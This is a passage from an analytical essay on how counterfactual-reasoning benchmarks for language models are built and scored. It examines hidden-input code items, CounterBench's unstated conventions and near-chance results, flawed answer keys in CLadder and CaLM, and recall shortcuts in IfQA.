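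They then made the generator reject many of the naive items, which reduced their overall share to 37.9%. This hardly worked for direct and indirect effects, where about nine in ten items remained naive. Items of these types are non-naive only if the intermediate variable and the outcome have a common cause, and small random graphs seldom contain one.

Overall, Qwen3-8B solved 29.3% of the naive items and 17.1% of the others. This understates the difference between comparable items, because questions about direct and indirect effects make up nearly half of the naive set and the model did badly on them in both sets. Within the plain counterfactual type, it solved 44.0% of the naive items and 12.1% of the others. Some of that difference may be due to arithmetic, because the naive item above takes one lookup, while the bishop item requires averaging over four combinations of how serious the dispute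 was and what the bishop did.

### A program with a hidden input

Vashishtha and colleagues designed their questions to depend on the observed outcome. A model gets the code of a short Python function with two inputs, x and r. It also gets the value of x and the output from one call, but not the value of r, which is the background factor. It then has to say what the output could have been for a different x with "everything else unchanged".

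In one example function, r is a random whole number from 2 to 8. If x is greater than 15, the function returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose x was 20 and the output was 23. What would the output have been if x had been 10?

| r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
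| Output for x = 10 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Output for x = 20, modulo 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Output for x = 10, modulo 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only r = 3 gives 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. The item passes the check because, without the observation, any of the seven values in the second row would be possible.

The functions used for training end with a modulo operation, so several values of r can explain the same output. If the function above returned its result modulo 3, an output of 0 for x = 20 would mean that r could be 4 or 6. With x = 10, these values give 0 and 2, so the correct answer is the set {0, 2}. Deleting the observation would add 1 to the set. Replacing it with an output of 2 would leave the set unchanged, because r could then be 3 or 7, which give 2 and 0. A designer who only swapped one observation for another might wrongly conclude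 that the item does not need the observed outcome.

Vashishtha and colleagues score these sets in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for the complete set with nothing added. F1 gives partial credit, combining the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model found. In the modulo 3 example, a model that finds only r = 4 and answers {0} has an F1 of 0.67, while a model that ignores the observation and answers {0, 1, 2} scores 0.8. This is less of a problem with larger divisors, because ignoring the observation then tends to add more wrong answers. Exact match is still the safer score for telling whether a model used the observation.

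### Hidden and revealed versions compared

Each item has a second version with the same code and the same observed call, but with the value of r stated. Vashishtha and colleagues report that strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25 to 40 points lower in accuracy when r was hidden. They attribute the drop mainly to failures of abduction.

They also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity, such as a service fee. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of these when the problem stated the quantity and 68.6% when it did not. This was the largest drop among the eight models they tested on word problems. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 79.7% to 73.1%.

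Exact-match scores on the hidden code items varied widely with the kind of program:

| Model | Short branching code | Longer branching code | Loops | Three hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. Dai and colleagues tested more recent open models on the short branching items, again without extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 60.1 and Olmo 3.1 32B had 65.2, compared with 50.6 for GPT-4o in the original paper. But o4-mini had already reached 91.1 in that paper, so the short items are probably too easy to measure the strongest models of late 2026 well. Dai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on their own new items, without extra reasoning. It solved 36% of the plain counterfactual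 items and 31% of those on the probability of necessity, from samples of 100 each.

*The Path Not Taken* (2026) gives models separate scores for running a program forwards, for reasoning backwards about it, and for both together. The models include GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

### What else changes when the input is hidden

The drop between the two versions does not measure abduction alone, because hiding r also adds a search. One of the printed functions contains a loop that runs x times and adds to two running totals. Whenever the first total is larger than the second, the loop subtracts 5 from it. With x = 10 the output was 36, and the question is what it would have been with x = 8.

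No simple formula recovers r here, because each subtraction depends on the totals so far. The natural approach is to try values. Ten passes through the loop with r = 8 give an output of 35, ten with r = 9 give 36, and ten with r = 10 give 37. So r is 9, and eight more passes give the answer, 23. When the item includes r, only those last eight passes are needed. A model that occasionally makes an error in a pass will therefore do worse on the version that hides r, even if its method is correct.

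Vashishtha and colleagues list "brute-force enumeration" of r among the typical failures in models' reasoning. But in their printed example, the model tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the function reproduces the observed output, which is a valid way to carry out abduction. If r is a whole number from 2 to 8, running the function seven times, once for each value, and keeping the values that fit completes the abduction step as *Transporting the Past* (2026) defines it.

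Enumeration goes wrong if the model stops at the first value that fits, which would miss r = 6 in the modulo 3 example, or if it never compares the results with the observed output. Another failure on the list, assuming that r is 3 because the problem otherwise looks too complex, does skip abduction.

The hidden version may also have several correct answers where the revealed version has one. On the short branching items, o4-mini scored 91.1 on F1 and 76.2 on exact match, so it often found only some of the correct answers, or all of them plus extras. Scores on the longer code were mostly as high or higher, which suggests that reading the program was not the main difficulty.

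GPT-4o and o4-mini are almost level in the column for three hidden inputs but far apart everywhere else. One possible reason is that some of these items are underspecified. The printed example gives no range for its three hidden inputs, so a model that searches more widely may find more combinations that fit the observed output. It could then list valid answers that are missing from the answer key. Dai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, include this benchmark among those whose items do not always contain enough information.

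A designer could separate some of these effects by adding a third version of each item, with r hidden and the observation deleted. In the example without the remainder, the model would have to list all seven possible outputs for x = 10. This requires it to enumerate possibilities and give a set of answers, but not to perform abduction. If a model did well on this version and badly once the observation was restored, neither the enumeration nor the answer format would explain the failure.

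Conversely, some items need the observed outcome but don't require the solver to work out the hidden quantity. In one word problem, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays came to $353.88, and the solver must find what eleven would have cost. The intended solution is to subtract the discounted price of six trays, $350.88, from the total to find a fee of $0.50 per tray, then calculate the cost of eleven trays, $648.78. But the whole bill is proportional to the number of trays, so multiplying $353.88 by 11/6 gives the same answer.

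Deleting the total makes this problem unsolvable, so it passes the check. A flat delivery charge of $3 would have produced the same total for six trays, but eleven trays would then have cost $646.28, and scaling the total would give the wrong answer. Vashishtha and colleagues use flat charges in other problems, and separate scores for the two kinds of problem would be informative.

### Inferring the noise in a regression

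Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used sequences of numbers instead of text. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers and three types of recurrent network from scratch on this one task, so their results concern what such networks can learn and say little about commercial chatbots. Each sequence contains up to 50 pairs of x and y that follow the rule

y = βx + u

The slope β is the same throughout a sequence, while the background factor u differs from pair to pair. After the pairs come an index, which picks out one of them, and a new value x′. The network has to predict what y would have been for that pair with x′ in place of x:

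y′ = βx′ + (y − βx)

The term in brackets is the u of the pair that the index picks out. A network can estimate the slope from all the pairs, but it can get this u only from that pair. Memorised answers don't help, because the slope changes from one sequence to the next.

All four types of network learned the task to some degree, and the transformer had the lowest error. When Miller and colleagues removed the transformer's attention layers, which pass information between positions in a sequence, it did no better than always guessing the average.

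They also prove that the answer can be written without u whenever x and the outcome together determine u. The formula above, for example, contains only the slope and observed values. If the noise multiplies instead, so that y = βxu, the formula simplifies to y′ = y × x′/x, which is the catering shortcut and doesn't even need the slope. With the modulo 3 function, x and the outcome don't determine u, so the answer is a set.

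In a second task, the networks receive a simulated history of predators and prey, with random disturbances to both populations. They must then produce the history that would have followed if the starting numbers had been different and the disturbances the same. Abduction here covers a whole sequence of events instead of a single pair. Transformers and recurrent networks both made some progress on the task, and neither was clearly better.

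A perfect answer to the regression task requires abduction, but a network can get close without it. In the main experiment, u has a variance of 1 around an average that the network can infer from the other pairs, while the target has a variance of 169. A network that had the correct slope but ignored the index would have a mean squared error of about 1, more than 99% below the target's variance. Miller and colleagues describe the transformer's error as near the optimum, which is well below 1 when there are enough pairs, so the network probably did infer u.

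Their results for other functions are less convincing, because a network that ignored the index could get errors about as small as theirs, which they point out were 10 to 70 times smaller than the variance. With multiplicative noise, their settings imply an error of about 0.046 for a network that ignores the index and otherwise predicts as well as possible. The full transformer's error was 0.044, and an attention-only version's was 0.067. When they passed the output through the tanh function, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1, the error from ignoring the index would be at most about 0.006, and the full transformer's error was 0.0058.

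Noise with a larger variance would make the difference easier to see. Moving the index to another pair while keeping the rest of the sequence the same would be a more direct test. In the linear task, a network that infers u should change its prediction by the difference between the two pairs' values of u, while a network that does not use the index should make the same prediction as before.

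## Fixing the correct answer, and what a score near chance can mean

An item can depend on the observed outcome and still have an answer key that a careful reader would dispute. Whoever writes the key decides both what the question means and what follows from it, so a system that interprets the question differently loses marks. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 have scored close to 50% on CounterBench, and it is hard to tell whether they failed to reason or interpreted the questions differently.

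### Equations, programs and people

Designers who start from equations can calculate the correct answer exactly, but they assume that the item's text conveys those equations. The sentence "The dose affects the response" would not convey them, because it fits both the additive and the multiplicative rule from the dose example.

Writing a counterfactual question as a program leaves less to interpretation. In the items that Dai and colleagues wrote in Python, the program first draws at random how each event would turn out under every combination of its direct causes. It then uses the same draws to build two versions of the case, one as it happened and one with the change. It discards any run whose actual version doesn't match the observation, which amounts to abduction by trial and error. All of these choices are visible in the code. The answer is still only about the program, however, and anyone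 who turns the code into a story has to state the same choices in words.

For questions about real events, benchmark designers usually have to rely on human agreement to decide the correct answer. This assumes that people read the question the same way and that the answer they agree on is right. People with the same training may also share a convention that outsiders don't know. CounterBench's answer key comes from equations, but two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference also answered 200 of the items, averaging 97.75% accuracy in four hours. So specialists can work out nearly all the answers from the text, though they may be using rules that the text doesn't state.

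### Closest worlds and backtracking

Ordinary counterfactual sentences don't fully specify which facts to hold fixed. On the account that the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. Whether the sentence is true therefore depends on what counts as close. In W. V. Quine's well-known example, the question is whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in the Korean War. Someone who holds the weapons of 1950 fixed will answer differently from someone who holds Caesar's knowledge fixed, and neither is mistaken.

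Lewis's closest worlds normally share the actual past until shortly before A, then depart from it through a small violation of natural law and follow the laws from then on. How much they resemble the actual world afterwards matters little. Lewis was replying to Kit Fine, who had objected that a nuclear war seems to be what would have followed if Nixon had pressed the button, even though a world where the wiring failed and nothing happened would be far more like ours than one with a war.

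A yes-or-no answer key is hard to write when equally close possible worlds give different answers. One example is the question "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian?" A world where both are Italian seems about as close to the actual world as one where both are French. Lewis counted both "Bizet would have been Italian" and "Bizet would not have been Italian" as false. On Robert Stalnaker's rival account, neither sentence is true or false. A benchmark that follows Lewis can accept "no" here, but "no" then means only that the outcome isn't guaranteed.

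Another dispute concerns backtracking, where changing an event also changes what led to it. In an example Lewis discussed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for a favour today, Jack would presumably refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis treated the first reading as standard but accepted that context can favour the second.

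Structural causal models rule out backtracking, because the do-operator leaves the causes of the changed variable as they were. Ruling it out can change the correct answer to a benchmark item. In the nonsense-word item discussed earlier, Blaf causes Ziklo, and either can lead through Trune to Lumbo. The listed answer is "yes", which is right only if Blaf would still have occurred without Ziklo. A reader who backtracks is marked wrong for answering "no", having reasoned that Blaf always produces Ziklo, so without Ziklo there was no Blaf, no Trune and no Lumbo.

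### How CounterBench is built

Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, generated 1,200 yes-or-no questions from structural causal models without any randomness in their equations. They replaced the names of events with invented words so that models could not answer from memory. The questions come at five levels of difficulty, set by the number of events, from five to nine. Chen and colleagues report that half the answers are "yes" at every level and within every query type. There are five types:

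- **Basic:** one event is changed, as in "if not X instead of X".
- **Joint:** two events are changed at once.
- **Nested:** one event is changed, and a second change is then supposed on top of it.
- **Conditional:** one event is changed, and the item also reports that another event was observed.
- **Backdoor:** the changed event and the outcome have a common cause.

The nested and joint question types overlap. In the printed nested template, the reader assumes that X did not occur and then that V4 did not occur either. A joint item also sets both events to "did not occur", so the calculation is the same. In a nested query as the term is normally used, the second event would take the value it would have had after the first change.

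Conditional items are also less counterfactual than they look. Chen and colleagues define them by the formula Y_x(u) | Z_x(u) = z, which takes the value of the observed event Z from the changed scenario. As explained earlier, conditioning on Z_x instead of Z gives an interventional query. The printed basic template includes no outcome. It lists a chain of causes and then changes the start of the chain, so a reader can infer nothing about the case beyond the fact that X occurred.

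### What "causes" has to mean

Take a shortened version of the basic template: "X causes V1, V1 causes Y. Would Y occur if not X?"

If only X can cause V1, and only V1 can cause Y, the equations are V1 = X and Y = V1, and the answer is "no".

Now suppose that X is sufficient for V1 but other things could produce it too, as rain is sufficient for a wet pavement. The equations become

V1 = X or U1
Y = V1 or U2

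where U1 and U2 stand for causes that the item doesn't mention. Without X, Y occurs if either of these is present, so the answer is open. Telling the reader that X and Y both occurred doesn't help. X would have produced V1 and then Y whether or not the other causes were there, so the observation carries no information about them.

The uncertainty grows with the length of the chain. If each event in a chain has an independent 10% chance of being caused by something unmentioned, Y would occur without X 19% of the time in the two-step example, 47% of the time in the full basic template, which has six steps, and 57% of the time in a nine-event chain, which has eight. Someone who made this modest allowance for other causes should therefore answer "yes" to a question about the nine-event chain whose listed answer would be "no". Many ordinary causal statements are looser still. For example, "Smoking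 causes cancer" doesn't imply that every smoker gets cancer or that nobody else does.

The phrase "together cause" is also ambiguous. In the printed conditional template, X and V1 together cause V2, which starts a chain leading to Y. The question is whether Y would occur if X had not, given that V1 was observed. If V2 needs both causes, the answer is "no". But people also say that rain and melting snow together caused a flood when either would have been enough, and on that reading V1 alone produces V2, so the answer is "yes". If the two causes are sufficient as a pair but V2 could also arise in some other way, the answer is undetermined.

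These items are solvable under a convention, probably that an event occurs exactly when its listed cause occurs, or when all of its causes occur if the item uses the word "together". Someone who works with structural equations would adopt this convention without much thought, since an equation with no background factor means the same thing. Dai and colleagues object that a statement like "Blaf causes Ziklo" need not mean that Blaf always produces Ziklo.

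### Where the "yes" answers come from

Under that convention, the printed basic, joint, nested and conditional templates all have the answer "no", because each removes an event that everything later in the chain depends on. The printed backdoor template contains no question, but removing X from it would also prevent Y. Since half the answers in each type are "yes", other items must have a different structure.

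When an item removes an event, a "yes" needs another event that did occur and that leads to the outcome by a route avoiding the removed event. Adding the word "or" is not enough, because if every other event in the item descends from X, removing X leaves nothing to set them off, however many alternative routes there are. The Blaf item has the route it needs, straight from Blaf to Trune. A designer could also get a "yes" by adding an event that did not occur, or by writing a rule in which the absence of one event produces another.

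The two answers therefore rest on different assumptions. A "no" requires that nothing outside the item can cause the outcome, while a "yes" requires that the remaining cause always works. Someone who accepts that causes always work but allows for unmentioned ones can derive some of the "yes" answers but none of the "no" answers. If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, that person still has to answer the undecided items, and might well give the same answer each time.

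### The scores side by side

Chen and colleagues tested ten models, most of them from 2024. Their "standard" prompt gives no special instructions. CausalCoT, a method from earlier work on causal questions, has the model write out the causal graph, classify the query, collect the given facts and formalise the problem before answering. CoIn, Chen and colleagues' own method, has the model work through abduction, action and prediction, and then recheck each value against the rules.

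In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) ran mostly newer models on the same 1,200 items. They prompted the commercial models for a one-word answer but do not specify the prompt for the open-weight models. Dai and colleagues used CounterBench as one of seven outside tests of their own training data and averaged three runs for each model.

| System | Tested by | Instructions | Accuracy |
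|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | Standard | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CausalCoT | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | CoIn | 89.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Chen and colleagues | Standard | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 50.3% |
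| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | Clarke and colleagues | One-word answer | 52.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Clarke and colleagues | Prompt not printed | 50.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Dai and colleagues | Prompt not printed | 68.3% |

Sampling error for a single run is about 3 points either way, so it cannot explain the 18-point gap between the two scores for Olmo 3.1 32B. Clarke and colleagues also report a lower score for the smaller Olmo 3 7B (50.4%) than Dai and colleagues do (58.2%). With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model than GPT-5.5, scored 66.1% in Dai and colleagues' results.

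These percentages are easier to compare after correcting for guessing. If a system solves a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. GPT-4o's three scores from Chen and colleagues would then correspond to solving about 6%, 52% and 79% of the items.

### A random forest at 79.1%

Clarke and colleagues also report that a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 79.1% on CounterBench without access to the causal structure. The classifier's inputs were surface features such as the question's length, the first few probabilities in it, and whether it contained strings like "and", "or", "not" and "instead of".

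The interpretation of this result depends on the forest's training data. Clarke and colleagues write that it "transfers" to CounterBench, which implies that they trained it on CLadder, an older generated benchmark that is the main subject of their paper. But they do not explicitly name the training set, and another of their results makes the CLadder explanation puzzling. CLadder has its own deterministic counterfactual questions, which are its closest match to CounterBench. On those, a forest with the same kind of features scored 48.6% in cross-validation, where each part of the data is tested with a classifier trained on the rest. It would be odd for a classifier to learn nothing useful about these questions and then do well on the similar ones in CounterBench.

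If Clarke and colleagues instead trained the forest on part of CounterBench and tested it on the rest, the result is easy to understand. An "or" makes a surviving route possible and therefore a "yes" more likely, while a plain chain of the kind printed always gives "no". A classifier trained on the answers could learn this pattern quickly, but a language model seeing the items for the first time could not, so we could conclude nothing about GPT-5.5 from the forest's lead over it.

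Either way, features that ignore what causes what predict about four-fifths of the correct answers. Accuracy below that level is weak evidence of reasoning if the system might have learned the same regularities. GPT-4o with CausalCoT (75.8%) and Olmo (68.3%) both score below it, while several of the CoIn results are well above it, including 91.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Explaining a score near 50%

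Chen and colleagues concluded that most models do no better than random guessing at counterfactual inference. Later authors have repeated this conclusion. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), for example, cites the near-random scores as further evidence that language models struggle with "what if" questions.

Inability is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's result, because the model got nine in ten items right once it had the CoIn instructions. It is even less plausible for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which answered 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly, although Clarke and colleagues suspect that such scores come from patterns models learned from CLadder data. Inability probably explains part of the result for the weakest models, such as GPT-3.5, which scored 50.6% with the standard prompt, 49.1% with CausalCoT and only 58.9% with CoIn.

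Models that reason in the text they write have no room to follow eight causal steps in a one-word answer. This limit could explain the gap between Olmo's two scores if Clarke and colleagues held it to one word, as they did the commercial models, and Dai and colleagues let it write out its working. Neither paper makes clear whether they did. The limit is also consistent with GPT-4o's improvement with CausalCoT. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning works through a problem before giving its one-word answer, and it still scored 50.3%.

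An unstated convention could affect a strong reasoning model as much as a weak one. It would also help explain why CoIn works so well, because its prompt tells the model to treat the causal statements as equations and includes worked examples. The prompt therefore supplies the convention along with the procedure, and either could account for the rise from 75.8% to 89.4%. Chen and colleagues classified the errors that models made with CausalCoT and attributed 86% of them to wrong inference after correct identification of the causal relations. Errors from a model that drew the right graph but allowed for unmentioned causes would seem to fall into the same category.

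Chen and colleagues mark three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Babbage-002, that gave the same answer to every item in four of the five query types and so scored exactly 50% on those types. On the fifth type, the backdoor items, they scored 52.5%, 52.5% and 47.5% respectively. Constant answers would also produce these scores if 105 of the 200 backdoor items had the same correct answer, but that would contradict the reported even split.

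Giving the same answer every time is different from guessing and needs its own explanation. A model might always answer "no" because it cannot follow the causal chain, because it has no room to work through it, or because it treats "would Y occur?" as "does the text guarantee Y?" and allows for causes that sometimes fail to produce their effects.

The newer results seem to include both nearly constant answers and answers that resemble guessing. Guessers on 1,200 balanced items would typically score within a point or two of 50%. The four open-weight models that Clarke and colleagues tested without further training scored 50.4%, 50.4%, 50.5% and 50.8%. Four guessers would all score that close to 50% only about 3% of the time, so these models may have given nearly the same answer to every item, which would also score about 50%. The nine scores for commercial models range from 48.6% to 52.2%,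 about the spread that guessing would produce, which suggests that these models gave some of each answer, with little relation to the correct answers.

For a strong reasoning model, this last pattern is hard to explain in any of these ways. A model that consistently backtracked or allowed for other causes would still be responding to the structure of each item, so its answers would usually match the key either more than half the time or less than half. The pattern may also come from a fault in how the prompts were sent or the replies were read, but such a fault cannot have affected every result, because models that Clarke and colleagues had fine-tuned on CLadder scored above chance.

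Scores well below 50% have causes other than guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 24.0% on the conditional items with the standard prompt, far too low for guessing on 250 balanced questions. Either it reliably chose the answer opposite to the key, or many of its replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". Chen and colleagues count unusable replies as wrong, and they attribute Babbage-002's 9.8% with CausalCoT mostly to such replies. A model that replied "this cannot be determined" might be marked wrong for the same reason.

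Rankings are also unreliable when scores cluster near chance. *The Illusion of What If* compares the order of six frontier models on CounterBench with their order on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. The rank correlation is 0.37, against 0.94 for the paper's own benchmark, and the paper suggests that the benchmarks capture complementary capabilities. But a random ordering of six models would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher with the index about a quarter of the time, so CounterBench's low correlation may reflect only noise.

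### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing results cannot settle the question because the prompts differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would keep the items and the model fixed, and separately vary the prompt's wording and how much room the model has to work through the problem.

One version would keep the one-word answer and add the convention: "Each event happens exactly when its listed cause happens. Causes joined by 'together' are all needed, and any one of the causes joined by 'or' is enough. Preventing an event does not change what came before it." Another version would keep the original wording and let the model write as much as it liked. For a model that does not reason before answering, the explanations lead to different predictions:

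| Main reason for the low score | Convention added, one-word answer | Original wording, room to work |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot trace the causal steps | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| Takes the wording differently | Rises | Stays low |
| Needs to write out the steps | Near 50% | Rises |

If only a version with both changes helped, the model would need both. CausalCoT roughly corresponds to the right-hand column and CoIn roughly to the combination, so the missing result is for a prompt that includes the convention and asks for a one-word answer. That result would be especially informative for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, since that model can already reason before it answers.

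The experimenter should report accuracy separately for items whose answer is "yes" and items whose answer is "no". A system that always says "no" gets 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second. A system that solves 40% of the items and says "no" to the rest gets 40% and 100%. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is 70%, which would look like moderate ability on both kinds if reported alone.

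Adding a third answer option, "cannot be determined", would show directly whether a model is allowing for unmentioned causes. Some items would need this as their correct answer, because otherwise a model could learn to avoid it. It would also help to include plain questions, such as "X did not happen. Did Y?", with the convention stated. A model that fails these has trouble following a chain of causes, so its failure on the counterfactual version would not show a specific problem with counterfactuals.

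### How often answer keys go wrong

Like CounterBench, other causal benchmarks contain underspecified items. Dai and colleagues hand-checked 50 randomly chosen items each from CLadder, CaLM and their own dataset. They found eight problematic items in CLadder: two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer. They found four ambiguous items in CaLM and no problems in their own dataset. They give no count for CounterBench but cite its Blaf item as an example of ambiguity.

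Because the samples are so small, the true rate of problems could plausibly be from 8% to 29% for CLadder and from 3% to 19% for CaLM. Dai and colleagues were also comparing their own dataset with its competitors.

One of their examples is a plain error. In a CLadder item, 52% of cases are "zuph", and the probability of "uvzi" is 58% in those cases and 23% in the others. The overall probability is therefore 41.2%, but the listed answer is that uvzi is more likely than not. Another example is ambiguous. The question is whether a captain "negatively affects" a prisoner, and the figures give the probability of the prisoner's death. "Negatively" could mean either that the captain harms the prisoner or that he lowers the probability of death.

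Some of the other examples are open to argument. Dai and colleagues say that one CLadder item lacks information because it concerns the effect of "jyka" on "kwox" through "yupt" but gives no probabilities for yupt. But the item says that jyka affects kwox only through yupt and rules out unmentioned factors, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect. Kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka, so the effect is zero as far as the rounded figures show, and the listed answer of "no" is correct.

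A CaLM item from outside the sample is similar. It asks about the effect of income on job title. Dai and colleagues object that education influences both and that the item omits the probabilities needed to adjust for it. The text says that education affects "salary" and that "income" affects job title. Dai and colleagues are right if the two words mean the same thing. If they refer to different variables, there is no common cause, and the listed answer of −0.3546 is the difference between the two probabilities given. The flaw is in the wording, and a system could calculate correctly on either reading.

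Errors like these limit what even a perfect system can score. If the sample is representative of CLadder and the count of eight is right, then out of every 50 items such a system would get 42 right, match the key by luck on about half of the seven undetermined ones, and miss the one with the wrong key, for a score of about 91%. To score much higher, a system would have to match the key more often than chance on the undetermined questions, perhaps because it had learned patterns in the benchmark's answer key.

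## Keeping remembered facts from answering the question

A system can match an answer key without counterfactual reasoning if it has memorized the answer. One question in IfQA is when the Tokyo Olympics would have started if Covid-19 had not spread around the world. The listed answer is 24 July 2020, the date originally planned. A system trained on the Wikipedia article can give that date without considering what else would have been different.

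For *IfQA*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to write more than 3,800 questions of this kind about Wikipedia passages. About three quarters of the answers are phrases copied from the passage. One question is which country is likely to go underwater first if sea levels keep rising faster. Yu and colleagues point out that this amounts to asking for the lowest-lying country. The question is also about the future, so there is no actual outcome to reason from.

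Some items can be answered from a remembered fact, without the reasoning they are meant to test. For example, if Mount Everest (8,848 metres) dropped by 300 metres, which mountain would be the highest? The intended solution is to subtract 300 and compare the result with the height of K2, 8,611 metres. But a system that just names the second-highest mountain also answers K2. If the drop were 200 metres, Everest would still be the highest, so the remembered answer would be wrong.

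GPT-3 matched the reference answer on about 25% of the questions from memory, and on 46% when it also received Wikipedia passages found by keyword search, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right fact. But a smaller trained model answered only 225 of the 540 questions for which the right passage was among those it had retrieved.

### Causal parrots

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) examined 39 datasets and tasks in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* and concluded that models could probably solve many of them by retrieving knowledge. One was CRASS, which consists of 275 counterfactual questions according to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Yang and colleagues grouped it with tests that offer a few fixed options. A model may do well on these by choosing the option whose words go best with the question. The review also cites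 evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much of a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

The phrase "causal parrots" comes from *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023). The causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule out learning about causes from observation alone, however much data a model sees, yet language models often answer causal questions correctly. The paper argues that this is because the text they learn from already contains causal conclusions. For example, a scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring temperatures at many altitudes, but a language model can read that conclusion on Wikipedia and learn that certain answers tend to go with certain questions. It will learn false causal claims in the same way.

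Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is what happens whenever language models succeed at causal inference. Their argument shows that models can succeed this way, but not that they always do. This explanation fits the Olympics question well, but it poorly explains success on the dose item from earlier sections if the numbers are new, because then no text contains the answer.

There is also a good case for allowing recall. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have survived without a drug has to know what the drug does, and probably learned it by reading. The three-step procedure starts from a causal model and works the same way wherever that model came from. Zečević and colleagues themselves write that the origin of a causal fact does not matter for answering a query with it. Yang and colleagues call commonsense knowledge necessary for causal reasoning but not sufficient. In *Understanding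 Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) thought that models could already answer questions from existing causal knowledge "as combined domain experts", but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

A system can go wrong by recalling an answer instead of the knowledge needed to work it out. Suppose a drinking glass fell onto a stone floor and did not break. Would it have broken if the floor had been concrete? "Probably not" is the better answer, because this glass survived a fall onto something about as hard. A system that only recalls that glasses usually break on concrete would answer "yes". To answer well, it needs general knowledge about floors and glasses, but it also has to use what happened to this glass.

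### What the remedies measure instead

Designers have tried several ways to stop recall from supplying the answer. Each also changes what the test measures.

| Change to the items | What it prevents | What a good score then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names for events | Recalling facts about those events | Following stated rules, with no need for real-world knowledge |
| A premise that contradicts fact | Getting the answer right by recalling the fact | Following the premise and suppressing a learned answer |
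| Events from after the model's training | Recalling those events, until newer models train on them | Reading about new events and applying older knowledge to them |
| Similar questions with opposite answers | Copying the answer to a similar question | Telling the questions apart, by reasoning or by knowing the facts |

CounterBench uses invented names, the method that removes the most remembered knowledge from the question. Invented names also remove the need to decide which facts about the drug are relevant, which is the part of the task that matters most to the doctor.

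### Vegetarian cats and addition in base nine

A contradictory premise can contain words that hint at the answer. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios*, gave five language models a context such as "If cats were vegetarians" and compared the probabilities of two endings, one where families feed cats cabbages and one where they feed them fish. A model could favour cabbages just because the word "vegetarians" appears nearby. To check for this, the researchers added a version that continues "In reality, families feed cats with", where the right ending is fish.

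The table gives the percentage of generated items on which each model preferred the "cabbages" ending. The percentage should be low in the first and last columns and high in the middle one.

| Model | Because cats are carnivores | If cats were vegetarians | If cats were vegetarians … In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
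| GPT-2 | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference much when the text returned to reality. Without the last column, MPNet looks nearly as good as GPT-3. On a smaller set adapted from psychology experiments, though, even GPT-3's figure fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

However, models showed a stronger preference for the counterfactual ending on items where their knowledge of the real-world fact was also stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained more text about such facts, including more "what if" sentences.

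Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, 47 + 25 is 72 in ordinary arithmetic but 73 in base nine, where you carry at nine instead of ten. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. To check whether a model understood the altered rule, they also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base nine.

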